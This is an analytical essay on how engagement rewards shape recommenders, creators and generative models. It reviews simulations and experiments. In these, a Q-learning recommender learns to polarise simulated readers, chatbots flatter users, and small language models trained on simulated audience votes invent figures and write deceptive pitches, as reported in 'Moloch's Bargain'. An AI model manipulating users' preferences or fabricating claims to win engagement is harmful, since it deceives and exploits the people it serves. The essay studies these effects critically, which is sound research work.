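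Ordinary learners with a γ of zero almost always passed. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. It compared learners only on their reward in the last round before each replacement. With large populations and frequent replacement, many learners ended up cooperating, although the reward and γ had not changed. A learner that had cooperated earlier entered the measured round with a bonus, so the outer loop tended to copy it.

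The same could happen in product testing, though Krueger and colleagues did not study that. Suppose a company gives two versions of a generator to separate groups of viewers for a month, then keeps the version with more watch time in the final week. Even if training rewarded each version only for the clip on screen, the version that happened to build stronger habits in the first three weeks has an advantage in the fourth, and the company keeps it.

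Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner collects the benefit of its investment. In the company's case, this would mean reshuffling viewers between versions before measuring watch time. In the game, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although some small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to a fifth of the time. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, can fail even without an outer loop. With a γ of zero, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a particular starting set-up.

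The researchers then built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click and put one at the top of the page. Showing an article always increased that user type's interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interested them. The network could therefore become more accurate either by learning to predict its users better or by ending up with more predictable users.

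With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, and the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. At equal accuracy, these changes were larger than without it only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, which suggests that only fairly capable predictors exploited the incentive. Context swapping did not help here.

The experiment tests whether the outer loop amplifies the change that recommendations cause in simulated users. It can't show that recommendations change people, because the researchers wrote that effect into the simulation. The loop amplified the change only when user types began in roughly equal numbers and loyalty changed faster than interests. In the main runs, the rate for loyalty was ten times the rate for interests.

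### Polarising simulated readers

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender to plan ahead, whereas Krueger and colleagues looked at learners meant to be short-sighted. Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as manipulating users' opinions through recommendations to raise long-term engagement. They count a system as exploiting user tampering only if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect users' preferences.

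Their recommender made 30 recommendations per session, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each click earned a reward of 1, and γ was 0.999. Each of the five simulated users had a probability of clicking on each source. The "strong left" user had a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. The researchers drew on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing article, her probability of clicking on left-wing ones was multiplied by a random factor averaging more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 75 per cent. Right-wing users responded to left-wing articles in the same way, becoming more likely to click on right-wing ones.

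The Q-learning algorithm found a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it recommended centrist and left-wing articles, and her clicks revealed her leanings. During the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which she seldom clicked. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which she was now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users and used the same strategy on users who were not part of its training.

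The algorithm gave the centrist user mostly centrist articles, because the simulation included no polarising effect on centrists. This comparison is the best evidence that it was responding to a causal link and not polarising everyone by accident. Later experiments found similar selectivity in language models, some of which learned to target vulnerable users.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the effect lasts. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. If 29 recommendations remain and the effect is permanent, the article makes up for that loss by raising her click rate on left-wing articles by 2.6 per cent, from 40 to about 41 per cent. If the effect halved with each later recommendation, the initial rise would have to be 37.5 per cent, from 40 to 55 per cent.

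A crude alternative policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had got the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the polarising strategy even though a less manipulative one would have done about as well. The comparison doesn't establish that manipulation added little reward, because about a third of the random recommendations also went to the opposing side, so the alternative gained from some polarisation too.

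### Estimating the change and penalising it

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which shares some authors with the 2024 analysis, proposes a safeguard. Before releasing a new recommender, a company would predict how it will change users and train it to avoid suspicious changes.

The prediction comes from a model trained on logs of what users saw and chose. The model estimates a user's preferences, uses them to predict her next choice, and adds that simulated choice to her history. Repeating this shows how her preferences might develop under a recommender she has never used. The researchers must assume how preferences lead to choices, because the logs don't record preferences.

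Deciding which changes are suspicious is harder. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a bad change. Instead, they measure how far the system moves users from two reference points, which are the preferences they started with and those they would have developed under random recommendations. They call the latter natural preference shifts. The training objective becomes

current engagement + a × score under starting preferences + b × score under natural preferences

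where a and b are weights. A recommender that changes users until they enjoy its selection does well on the first term but badly on the other two.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. The users began close together, and each gradually adopted preferences that the recommendations seemed likely to satisfy. This behavior was based on an economic theory of chosen preferences. The researchers also made choices more predictable in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could earn more engagement from users who moved there. Each score in the table is a total averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

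| Recommender | Current engagement | Score under starting preferences | Score under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning earned the most engagement by moving users to one part of the circle, where they happily chose items they would earlier have valued at almost nothing. The short-sighted recommender moved them the same way, though less strongly. The penalty largely stopped the movement under reinforcement learning, but engagement fell by about 30 per cent, a large loss for a company that depends on it.

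These results used the simulated users' true preferences, which no real company could observe. The model trained on logs ranked the two reinforcement learning systems correctly but showed only about three-fifths of the true difference in total score. It scored the unpenalised system too highly, and that is the system a safety check would most need to catch. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the incentive to manipulate users would lead reinforcement learning to do so, and that real settings may lack this property.

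The penalty also discourages welcome changes. A viewer who comes to love tram restoration has moved away from her starting preferences, and she might never have developed that interest from watching random clips. The method is also harder to apply to a generator, which has no catalogue from which to draw random clips. A developer would need a substitute, such as the output of the original model before engagement training. The logs also contain no reactions to kinds of clip that nobody has made before. The usual KL penalty can't replace this one, because it limits changes in the generator's output rather than in viewers' preferences.

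### Whose preferences should count

The tram enthusiast may be glad of her new hobby, but a viewer drawn into conspiracy theories may be equally glad of his. Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask which version of a person a system should serve when it can change that person. In their example, Bob scores conspiracy content at −100 before it converts him and +100 afterwards. A system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur will convert him if it has at least three steps. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning on engagement have roughly this objective, because each click or minute of viewing reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

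The researchers compare eight objectives and find faults in all of them.

| Whose judgement the system serves | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Favours making him easier to please |
| The user at the end | Permits any influence he ends up approving of |
| The user at the start | Can lock in views he would have outgrown |
| The user as he would have become without the system | Gives up on helping him improve beyond that, and can still favour harmful influence |
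| The user at each moment, with a ban on altering his natural course | May leave the system with little to do |
| The user at the present step only | Still favours clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| One version of him treated as authoritative | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version he could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

Serving a user's initial preferences can be unsafe. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him believing in them and draw him back if he loses interest. Retraining on his latest preferences may not help, since by then he asks for more of the same. Serving the initial preferences can also change them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system serving his original ambition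 would encourage him to become a poet and keep him in that life after he came to hate it.

The last objective in the table is the researchers' own proposal. It accepts a system only if every version of the person would judge it at least as good as having no system. Among those that pass, it rules out any that could be improved for one version without making another worse off. This protects Bob only by doing nothing, because his two selves disagree about every conspiracy clip.

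The mathematics alone can't determine which self is right. If the example were about difficult music instead of conspiracy theories, with the same numbers, many people would welcome the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make moral judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

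This complicates the idea of audience value, since what a viewer endorses on reflection may depend on what she has been watching. Altman's six-month test for Sora relies on the judgement of people whom the app may have changed in that time. The test could still catch an app that leaves people unhappy if it were used as an occasional check, but it would be much riskier as a training reward, because a system could raise its score by changing the standards users apply when they look back.

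### How far the worry applies to real systems

A sceptic could still doubt that this matters in practice, because real recommenders mostly predict the response to the next item, and a single clip probably has little effect on anyone's preferences. The simulations assume strong effects and then show that algorithms exploit them. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues conceded much of this, writing that recommenders had traditionally been short-sighted and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs.

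They also described optimising for long-term engagement as a growing trend, with notable work from YouTube and Meta. Where training still rewards only the next response, the sceptic's argument about the training itself is strong. But companies also choose between versions of a system, and Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that this selection can favour influence on the audience even when training does not reward it.

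Weak effects protect viewers better, but less so as horizons lengthen. Suppose the habit-forming clip still lowers the immediate reward by 0.2 but adds only 0.002 to each later step. It then raises the total discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.99. Without discounting, however, it adds 2 over the next 1,000 clips. If viewers' average rewards differ with a standard deviation of 0.1, an experiment would need about 49,000 viewers in each group to detect the difference reliably. A large platform has that many, but it would have to know which clip to test. A learning algorithm has to find the same small effect among those of thousands of other clips, and may never do so.

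The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues cites two real-world cases, clickbait and sycophancy (chatbots flattering users or agreeing with them), but they are inconclusive. Both can raise the reward immediately, so they support the concern about short-sighted systems more than the concern about long-term manipulation.

A generator could weaken the sceptic's case even if the horizon stays the same, because it can produce clips that affect viewers more strongly than any in a ranker's catalogue. The amount of content each reward covers also matters. If one reward covers an hour-long personalised episode, the generator can use the first ten minutes to change what the viewer wants and the remaining fifty to supply it, while the training algorithm treats the whole episode as a single step.

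## Producers and platforms: what engagement rewards lead them to make

A ranker depends on what people upload, and if cliffhangers bring views, people will upload more of them. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a game in which creators compete for a place in the feed.

Each creator makes one clip and decides how much quality and how many gaming tricks to put into it. A trick is anything that raises engagement but makes the clip worse for the viewer, such as a misleading thumbnail. Quality also raises engagement, but costs more for the same gain. When a viewer arrives, the platform rules out any clip that would leave her worse off than her next-best option, then recommends the most engaging of the rest. The creator of that clip receives a prize worth 1. All the creators bear their production costs whether or not anyone watches. In one version of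 the game,

engagement = quality + tricks

viewer's benefit = baseline + quality − tricks ÷ tolerance

creator's cost = quality + k × tricks

The baseline is a clip's value to the viewer if its creator put no effort into it. The less tricks bother her, the higher her tolerance. The effort that tricks take relative to quality is k, which is at least 0 and less than 1.

In the model's equilibrium, no creator could do better by changing strategy alone. Because tricks take less effort than quality to gain engagement, each creator uses as many as the viewer will put up with. Once the tricks exhaust her baseline tolerance, any further trick must come with extra quality to stop her leaving. If viewers are all alike and tricks take some effort, clips with more tricks therefore have at least as much quality as clips with fewer, and even the best clips contain clickbait.

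### Dearer tricks and random feeds

Suppose two creators compete, every viewer has a tolerance of 1, and the baseline is zero. Every clip then contains equal amounts of quality and tricks. Creators vary their effort unpredictably, since a rival could narrowly beat any predictable clip. The winner puts in effort worth two-thirds of the prize on average, so the winning clip's average quality is (2 ÷ 3) ÷ (1 + k).

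| Price of tricks (k) | Average quality watched | Viewer's average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Above 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first three rows illustrate one of the paper's more surprising theorems, that average quality falls as tricks take more effort. Creators still need the tricks to win, so they have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make tricks easier to learn.

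The last column makes that advice less attractive, because it shows that the viewer gains nothing from the extra quality. The tricks that come with it cancel it out. The last row is outside the range the paper covers but follows from the same formulas. Once tricks cost more than quality, creators stop using them and the viewer finally benefits. A weak penalty on clickbait could therefore lower quality, while a strong one would raise the viewer's benefit.

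The theorem assumes that viewers are alike and can judge a clip before watching it. If viewers discover a trick only after watching, creators don't need to make up for it with quality, so both the link between tricks and quality and the case for cheap tricks may not hold.

A feed ranked by engagement can also serve viewers worse than one that picks at random from the clips they would accept. Suppose the baseline, a viewer's benefit from a plain clip, is 1 and tricks take no effort to add. Under engagement ranking, creators add tricks until her benefit falls to zero. Under random selection, extra effort wins no extra views, so creators upload plain clips and she gets a benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random selection is better for viewers whenever viewers are all alike and the baseline is positive. If the baseline is zero or less, viewers get no benefit from either feed.

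In the researchers' examples with two kinds of viewer, engagement ranking beats random selection when the viewers' tolerances are fairly close and loses when they are far apart. A likely reason is that creators who want to attract both groups must satisfy the less tolerant one, so the more tolerant viewers get better content than they would have accepted.

When viewers differ, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, though no platform can observe quality directly. This happens if there are many groups with well-separated tolerances, because each creator then aims at one small group, and the expected reward is too small to justify much investment. If viewers are all alike, ranking by engagement always produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

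The researchers tested the link between tricks and quality with Twitter data from 1,730 people, who had answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They used the number of favourites to measure quality and the tweet author's apparent anger to measure tricks. The correlation was 0.13 in personalised feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones, and it was indistinguishable from zero for non-political tweets in chronological feeds. This is weak evidence of a link because favourites are a form of engagement, and angry tweets could collect more of them without being any better. Many other emotions, including pleasant ones, also correlated positively with favourites, so perhaps emotional tweets get more favourites in general.

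### How strongly people respond to attention

The game assumes that creators want to be seen. In *Paying Attention*, Srinivasan (2023) measured how much attention changes what people post, first on Reddit, where most users are anonymous and the company does not pay them. From more than two billion posts, he picked out each author's first viral post, defined as one in the top fifth by upvotes (at least 21). He then compared the author's output in the 30 days before and after that post with the output of users around a randomly chosen post that had not gone viral.

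Reddit authors who went viral posted 183 per cent more over the following month, up from about one post to about three. The average score of their posts did not change. Among about 9,000 TikTok producers, the increase was 190 per cent, from roughly seven videos a month to twenty, and likes per view rose by a fifth. On both platforms the effect levelled off at a low level of attention. Reddit authors whose post got a little over 20 upvotes increased their posting about as much as those whose post got more than 500.

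However, going viral is not random. Someone who has just become keener or more skilled may both post more and have a hit, and the Reddit users' output did rise slightly in the two days before they went viral. Srinivasan argues that a sudden jump in output followed by a gradual fade does not look like growing skill. The TikTok figure is harder to interpret because the sample probably over-represents frequent posters and successful TikTok users can hope to earn money.

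Srinivasan also ran an experiment in which more than a thousand automated accounts added three or six friendly comments, written by a language model, to randomly chosen Reddit posts. Three comments led posters to post about 15 per cent more over the next week, but six had no detectable effect. When there were six, readers voted the comments down more often and were 61 per cent more likely to accuse the commenters of being bots. Srinivasan suggests that disliked comments discourage people, but he based this on an analysis he made after seeing the results. The experiment shows that attention can increase posting, but it covered only a dozen forums, on subjects such as cats and odd photographs, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is in general.

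This gives a platform that relies on human creators a reason to show viewers some bad posts. In Srinivasan's accompanying model, the platform wants as many users as possible, and viewers dislike bad posts. It may still show some of them, because a beginner who gets no response stops posting before making any good ones. If the supply of posts were fixed, it would show no bad posts.

### When a clip costs almost nothing

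A person who gets no views eventually gives up, but an automated account can keep posting as long as the expected income from another clip exceeds the cost of making it. If a hit earns $100, clips that cost $20 each break even when one in five is a hit, and clips that cost two cents each break even when one in 5,000 is.

When clips cost little to make, a producer can also make enough of them to be almost certain of a hit. If each clip independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a hit, ten clips give a 1 per cent chance of at least one, a thousand give 63 per cent, and 5,000 give more than 99 per cent. The producer can then make variations on whichever clip succeeded.

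The time people spend watching videos does not grow with the number of videos available. People already upload about 34 million videos a day to TikTok alone, according to *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*. If uploads doubled and viewing time stayed the same, the average video would get half as many views. That would hurt a bulk producer less than someone who spends a weekend making one video, so cheap generation may change who makes media as well as how much is made.

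In the game between creators, the result depends on which costs fall. If generation made both quality and tricks ten times cheaper, clips in the two-creator example would contain ten times as much of both, and the viewer's benefit would remain at zero. If only tricks became cheaper, quality would also rise, as long as viewers could still recognise the tricks. With generated media, they may not be able to. An invented doctor with a convincing manner costs almost nothing to produce, while checking the medical advice costs as much as before, and a viewer may be unable to tell whether anyone has checked it.

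### Paying by the view

Facebook's invitation-only performance bonus paid creators for engagement on their posts, according to Engadget's *Meta is expanding its bonus program that pays creators for Facebook posts*. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* traced bizarre AI-generated images on Facebook to people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines who were earning money from the program. They learned how to do this from YouTube videos and guides sold on Telegram. One instructor showed his audience an AI-generated image of a starving old man covered in insects and advised them to make pages of similar pictures. He recommended targeting American viewers because advertisers pay more to reach them.

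The instructor claimed that Facebook paid 100 dollars per 1,000 likes. That figure comes from a sales pitch rather than a payment record, and people who teach a money-making scheme have reason to exaggerate its returns. There is better evidence that Facebook made the payments than of how much it paid. Sherwood News' *Meta, like Twitter, is also paying people to generate AI slop* found a similar trade around Twitter's revenue-sharing programme. In both cases, people did variant testing by hand, without needing to train a generator on engagement. They watched which images did well and prompted for more.

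Creators also respond to changes in what a platform promotes. Adam Aleksic, who makes videos about language, says in *How Influencers Use Language to Capture Your Attention* that he started making longer videos when TikTok began to favour them, because he expected to lose his audience otherwise. TikTok built the same preference into its payments in March 2024. Its Creator Rewards Program pays only for videos longer than a minute and takes account of originality, play duration, search value and engagement, according to The Blog Herald's *TikTok's Creator Rewards Program and YouTube's new watch-hour wall* (2026). TikTok said it did not want to favour accounts with an excessive number of videos.

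Other platforms have since cut payments for bulk material. The Verdict article *X's monetisation overhaul will hit aggregators and clickbait hard* describes measures by three companies. In 2025 Meta acted against spammy and unoriginal posts on Facebook, and in July that year YouTube acted against mass-produced videos. In April 2026 X decided to cut payouts to high-volume aggregators to 60 per cent, with a further reduction to follow.

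YouTube explained its rules in more detail in July 2026. Mediasat's *YouTube не монетизуватиме три типи ШІ-контенту* (2026) describes three kinds of video that can cost a channel its income: near-identical videos made in bulk, videos that use shocking or emotionally manipulative material to get views, and videos with generated characters falsely presented as experts in medicine, finance, law or politics. Reviewers consider the channel as a whole, including its most-watched videos. Creators may still earn money from AI-generated video that has an original idea or a coherent story.

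These rules target tricks directly, but they remove only the payment. A channel without advertising income can still use its views to sell something else, and a system that ranks by engagement may keep recommending it. Snap went further at the end of July 2026, when it stopped both recommending and rewarding fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, according to News Anyway's *Social Platforms Tighten Rules on AI Slop* (2026). Snap had paid Spotlight creators over a million dollars a day when the feed launched in 2020. Facebook will limit the reach of AI-generated posts that carry no label, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*.

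Some of the new requirements are still based on engagement. Hutchinson's *YouTube announces changes to creator monetization* (2026) reports that from February 2027, YouTube will require twice as many watch hours from new channels that want to join its payment programme. A producer with thousands of cheap videos may meet that requirement more easily than someone who makes a good series for a small audience.

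### A platform that makes its own clips

PPC Land's *Platform payments fuel AI slop flood across social media* notes that several of the companies that pay for AI-made media are also developing tools to generate it. A platform that filled its feed from its own generator would keep all the advertising income. Suppose 1,000 views of a human-made clip bring in $10, of which the creator receives $4 and the platform keeps $6. A generated clip that brings in only $7 is more profitable for the platform if computing costs less than $1 per 1,000 views. The platform would then have reason to promote its own clips even when viewers found them less engaging.

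This saving exists only where the platform pays creators, and Srinivasan notes that most people who post on social media receive nothing. Their clips cost the platform less than generated ones would. Generation is especially expensive when each viewer gets a different clip, because the cost isn't spread across a large audience. At ten dollars per 1,000 views, one viewing earns one cent. A 20-second clip cost 15 dollars at the mid-2025 retail price of Veo 3 video with sound, which was 45 dollars a minute. That price would have to fall 1,500-fold for a single viewing to cover the cost of the clip. Until then, an advertising-funded platform has more reason to generate clips for large audiences than for individuals.

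Ownership also changes who bears the harm from deceptive tactics. Suppose a misleading thumbnail gains its clip one minute of viewing but later loses the app three minutes because viewers trust the feed less. If 1,000 creators share the feed equally, the one who used the thumbnail bears only a thousandth of that loss and still gains viewing overall. A platform that makes all the clips bears the whole loss, so it would do better not to use the thumbnail.

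This is probably the best economic argument for letting a platform own the generator, but it works only if the platform measures the later loss and cares about it. Ownership also ends the rivalry that makes creators invest in quality. In the game of Immorlica and colleagues, creators spend heavily to beat one another's clips, whereas a sole producer improves a clip only if total viewing rises enough to cover the cost. In Srinivasan's model, by contrast, ownership removes one reason for showing bad clips, because the platform no longer has to keep discouraged beginners happy.

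### Retention and competition

Defenders of the industry can reply that a platform that wastes people's time will lose its users. The Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally give up a significant amount of engagement for a small improvement in retention.

If an app loses 2 per cent of its users each month, the average user stays for 50 months. A trick that raises monthly viewing by 5 per cent increases the average user's total viewing only if the monthly loss stays below 2.1 per cent. A manager whose bonus depends on the next three months would still gain from the trick if the loss rose to almost 6.8 per cent. Whether a platform uses such tricks therefore depends heavily on how far ahead it looks and whether it can measure the added loss. To detect a rise from 2 to 2.1 per cent reliably within a month,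 an experiment needs about 315,000 users in each group, which a large platform can provide and a new one probably can't.

Some evidence supports the retention argument. The Integrity Institute reports that, in experiments, users consistently stay with a platform longer and spend more time on it when their feeds are ranked by predicted engagement than when they are chronological. This counts against a suggestion by Immorlica and colleagues that engagement ranking may fail to retain users, but it doesn't refute their model, in which ranking does harm by changing what creators make. Experiments that change the feed for only some users can't detect that harm, because both groups see posts from the same creators. The experiments also don't test whether ranking for quality would retain users better than ranking for engagement.

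The same source describes engagement as negatively related to quality, with clickbait, spam and scams among the most engaging material on many platforms. If both findings are right, people can keep returning to a feed even when its most engaging posts are its worst. They may come for the good posts and put up with the rest, or return from habit, or because everyone they know uses the app. Later experiments directly measure that last reason, a social trap. Rewarding retention can therefore favor habit-forming clips as well as good ones.

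The strength of this discipline depends partly on how a platform earns its money. An advertiser pays as much for clips a viewer watches after she has had enough as for clips she wanted. In the earlier example based on Kleinberg and colleagues' model, making the feed more moreish lengthened each visit from ten clips to twelve, while the viewer's net benefit fell from 2 to zero. The platform would then show more advertisements unless the number of visits fell by a sixth or more. Srinivasan proves a related result, that a platform maximising total views shows at least as much bad content as one maximising the number of users.

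Under a flat subscription, the platform earns nothing more from those two extra clips. If it generates them itself, they cost it money, so it would prefer a subscriber who watches ten, leaves satisfied and renews. But renewal shows only that she expects the service to be worth its price or has forgotten to cancel. The platform gains little from improving the service for someone who would have renewed anyway. If it also sells advertisements to subscribers, it again has an incentive to keep them watching.

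Competition protects viewers only if a rival offers them something better. If every app trains on watch time, the rivals may all offer much the same feed, and a viewer's best alternative is to stop watching. Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* mentions surveys about individual posts as a known remedy. These could reveal what viewers would prefer before they leave, but a platform has less reason to act on the answers if its users have nowhere better to go.

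## Laboratory experiments: training language models on simulated audiences

Competition gives creators a reason to use tricks, but a model that writes for them might not learn to use them. Developers usually train such models to be honest, and a prompt can include an instruction to stick to the facts. Two groups of researchers tested whether training on audience reactions overrides this training and these instructions. Both used other language models to simulate the audience's reactions. This let them collect thousands of reactions cheaply, without exposing real users to any dangerous advice the model learned to give.

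In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models compete for customers, votes and likes. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two fairly small models that anyone can download. In the sales task, the model turned an Amazon product description into a one-paragraph pitch. In the election task, it turned a candidate's biography into a short campaign message, and in the social media task, it turned a news article into a post meant to collect likes. Every prompt also included an instruction to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

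GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played all 20 personas in the audience. Each persona read two versions of a text, wrote down its thoughts and picked a version. The personas came from a dataset of short biographies, not a sample of American shoppers. The two that El and Zou print as examples are fictional characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

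### Turning votes into training

In El and Zou's first method, rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two versions of a pitch, reasoning before it writes each one. The personas vote, and the researchers discard the losing version. They then train the model to reproduce the winning pitch and the reasoning behind it, as they would train it on any other example text.

Training a model on the winning pitch is close to a very basic form of reinforcement learning. If the winner earns a reward of 1 and the loser 0, a simple policy-gradient algorithm would make the same first update, because it raises the log-probability of each output in proportion to its reward. A reinforcement learner would then write new pitches with its updated parameters, show them to the audience and repeat, whereas El and Zou's models made one pass through pairs that the original model had written. Most current reinforcement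 learning algorithms would also make the losing pitch less likely.

The procedure amounts to learning from best-of-n sampling with n = 2, which limits how far the models could move. Gao and colleagues used values of n up to 60,000. If the audience ranked all pitches consistently, a model that had learned to write exactly like the winners would beat the original model in two out of three contests.

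In the second method, text feedback, the model learns both to reproduce the winner and to predict what each of the 20 personas thought of the two versions. A persona might have written that it liked the mention of the material, which gives the model more information than a vote alone. These comments never become a reward, so text feedback is further from reinforcement learning than rejection fine-tuning is. El and Zou hoped that learning to predict the comments would also help the model write better pitches.

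### What the models gained

El and Zou measured the gains by making each trained model compete against its original version. The table shows how far each trained model's win rate exceeded 50 per cent, in percentage points.

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Elections | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
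| Social media | 5.4 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The abstract describes the largest of these figures as a 7.5 per cent engagement boost, meaning that Qwen's posts won 57.5 per cent of the time instead of 50. The total number of likes could not rise, because every simulated user had to like one of the two posts.

El and Zou also checked one of these results on people. For each of 49 products, they paired the original Llama's pitch with one from the version trained by text feedback. Each of 38 participants saw about half of the pairs and said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent in simulation.

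This is useful evidence that the gain was not specific to GPT-4o-mini, but it is weaker than it looks. The significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, although about 19 people judged each pair. If answers about the same pair had a correlation of 0.2, the result would not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The check also covered only the sales task, and nobody spent any money.

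### How much the harm rose

GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then checked the texts for harmful content. It checked sales pitches for unfair or deceptive commercial practices. For campaign messages and posts, "disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim that did not appear in the source. One trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing for which the article gave at least 78. The table shows the percentage of texts that GPT-4o flagged.

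| Content flagged | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Misrepresentation, sales | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language, elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Populist language, elections | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation, elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
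| Disinformation, elections | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement, social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Unsafe encouragement, social media | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation, social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Disinformation, social media | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The best-known result is a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. The number of posts with invented figures rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. For Llama, the number fell from about 80 to 57, although its posts also became more popular. Even after training, Qwen invented figures less often than Llama.

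The abstract also combines results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's harms. Only the social media figures all come from the same model.

El and Zou average the two training methods for each model and type of content, and count nine increases out of ten, which matches the table. Without the averaging, 18 of 20 figures rose. If each of the ten averages were equally likely to rise or fall, nine or more would rise only about 1 per cent of the time. However, the ten are not independent, because the same posts appear in more than one count.

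Most of the individual changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. With 1,024 texts in each condition, only two of the ten changes under text feedback are significant at the 5 per cent level in a simple test: Qwen's rise in invented figures on social media and Llama's fall. A test that compared texts about the same article might detect more. El and Zou repeated GPT-4o's checks three times, which measures the judge's consistency but not how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

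Their second experiment gives a rough idea of how noisy these rates are. They replaced the biographies with demographic profiles that listed only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a town or the country. The prompts for writing posts do not mention the audience, so the untrained models should have performed the same as before. Yet untrained Llama's disinformation rate on social media fell from 7.8 per cent in the first experiment to 5.9 per cent in the second, while untrained Qwen's rose from 1.7 to 2.7 per cent.

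With this audience, the trained models' wins increased by at least about as much as before, but harm rose in only six of the ten averages. Misrepresentation and populist language again increased for both models. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. El and Zou acknowledge that the results depend on the audience and the type of harm. They suggest that populist and exaggerated language appeals to most people, while the other harmful content may appeal to people with traits that appear only in the biographies.

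The judge was reasonably accurate. El and Zou labelled 100 texts by hand, ten positive and ten negative for each of the five checks, and agreed with GPT-4o on 88. Agreement was lowest for unsafe encouragement, at 16 of 20. But with so few texts, eight correct out of ten could reflect a true accuracy between about 44 and 97 per cent. The populism check also looks for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which a candidate may use sincerely and truthfully.

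### Did deception win the votes?

The results in "Moloch's Bargain" don't support attributing most of the models' gains to dishonesty, although the title suggests it. Under text feedback, the share of Qwen's posts with invented figures rose by 3.1 percentage points. Even if each extra post went from an even chance of winning to a certain win, together they would add only about 1.6 points to Qwen's share of wins, which rose by 7.5. In Llama's sales pitches, about three more misleading pitches in 1,024 could account for at most 0.2 points of a 5.9-point gain.

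Qwen's sales pitches also show harm without any real gain. Rejection fine-tuning raised misrepresentation by 57 per cent, from about nine pitches to 15, but hardly changed the share of wins. El and Zou report strong correlations between gains and harm for eight of the ten combinations of model and content, but each correlation is based on at most three data points, one each for the original model and its two trained versions.

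Style is the more likely explanation for most of the gain, although GPT-4o's checks may have missed other kinds of deception. A livelier, more specific pitch wins more votes, and a model that learns to be specific will sometimes invent a detail. In El and Zou's example, the original pitch for a watch case does not mention the material. One trained version refers to "high-quality materials", and the other specifies silicone, which is not in the product description. If this explanation is right, a company could discard pitches with invented details and keep most of the extra sales. However, it would have to check for those details, and it would have no reason to do so if it looked only at sales.

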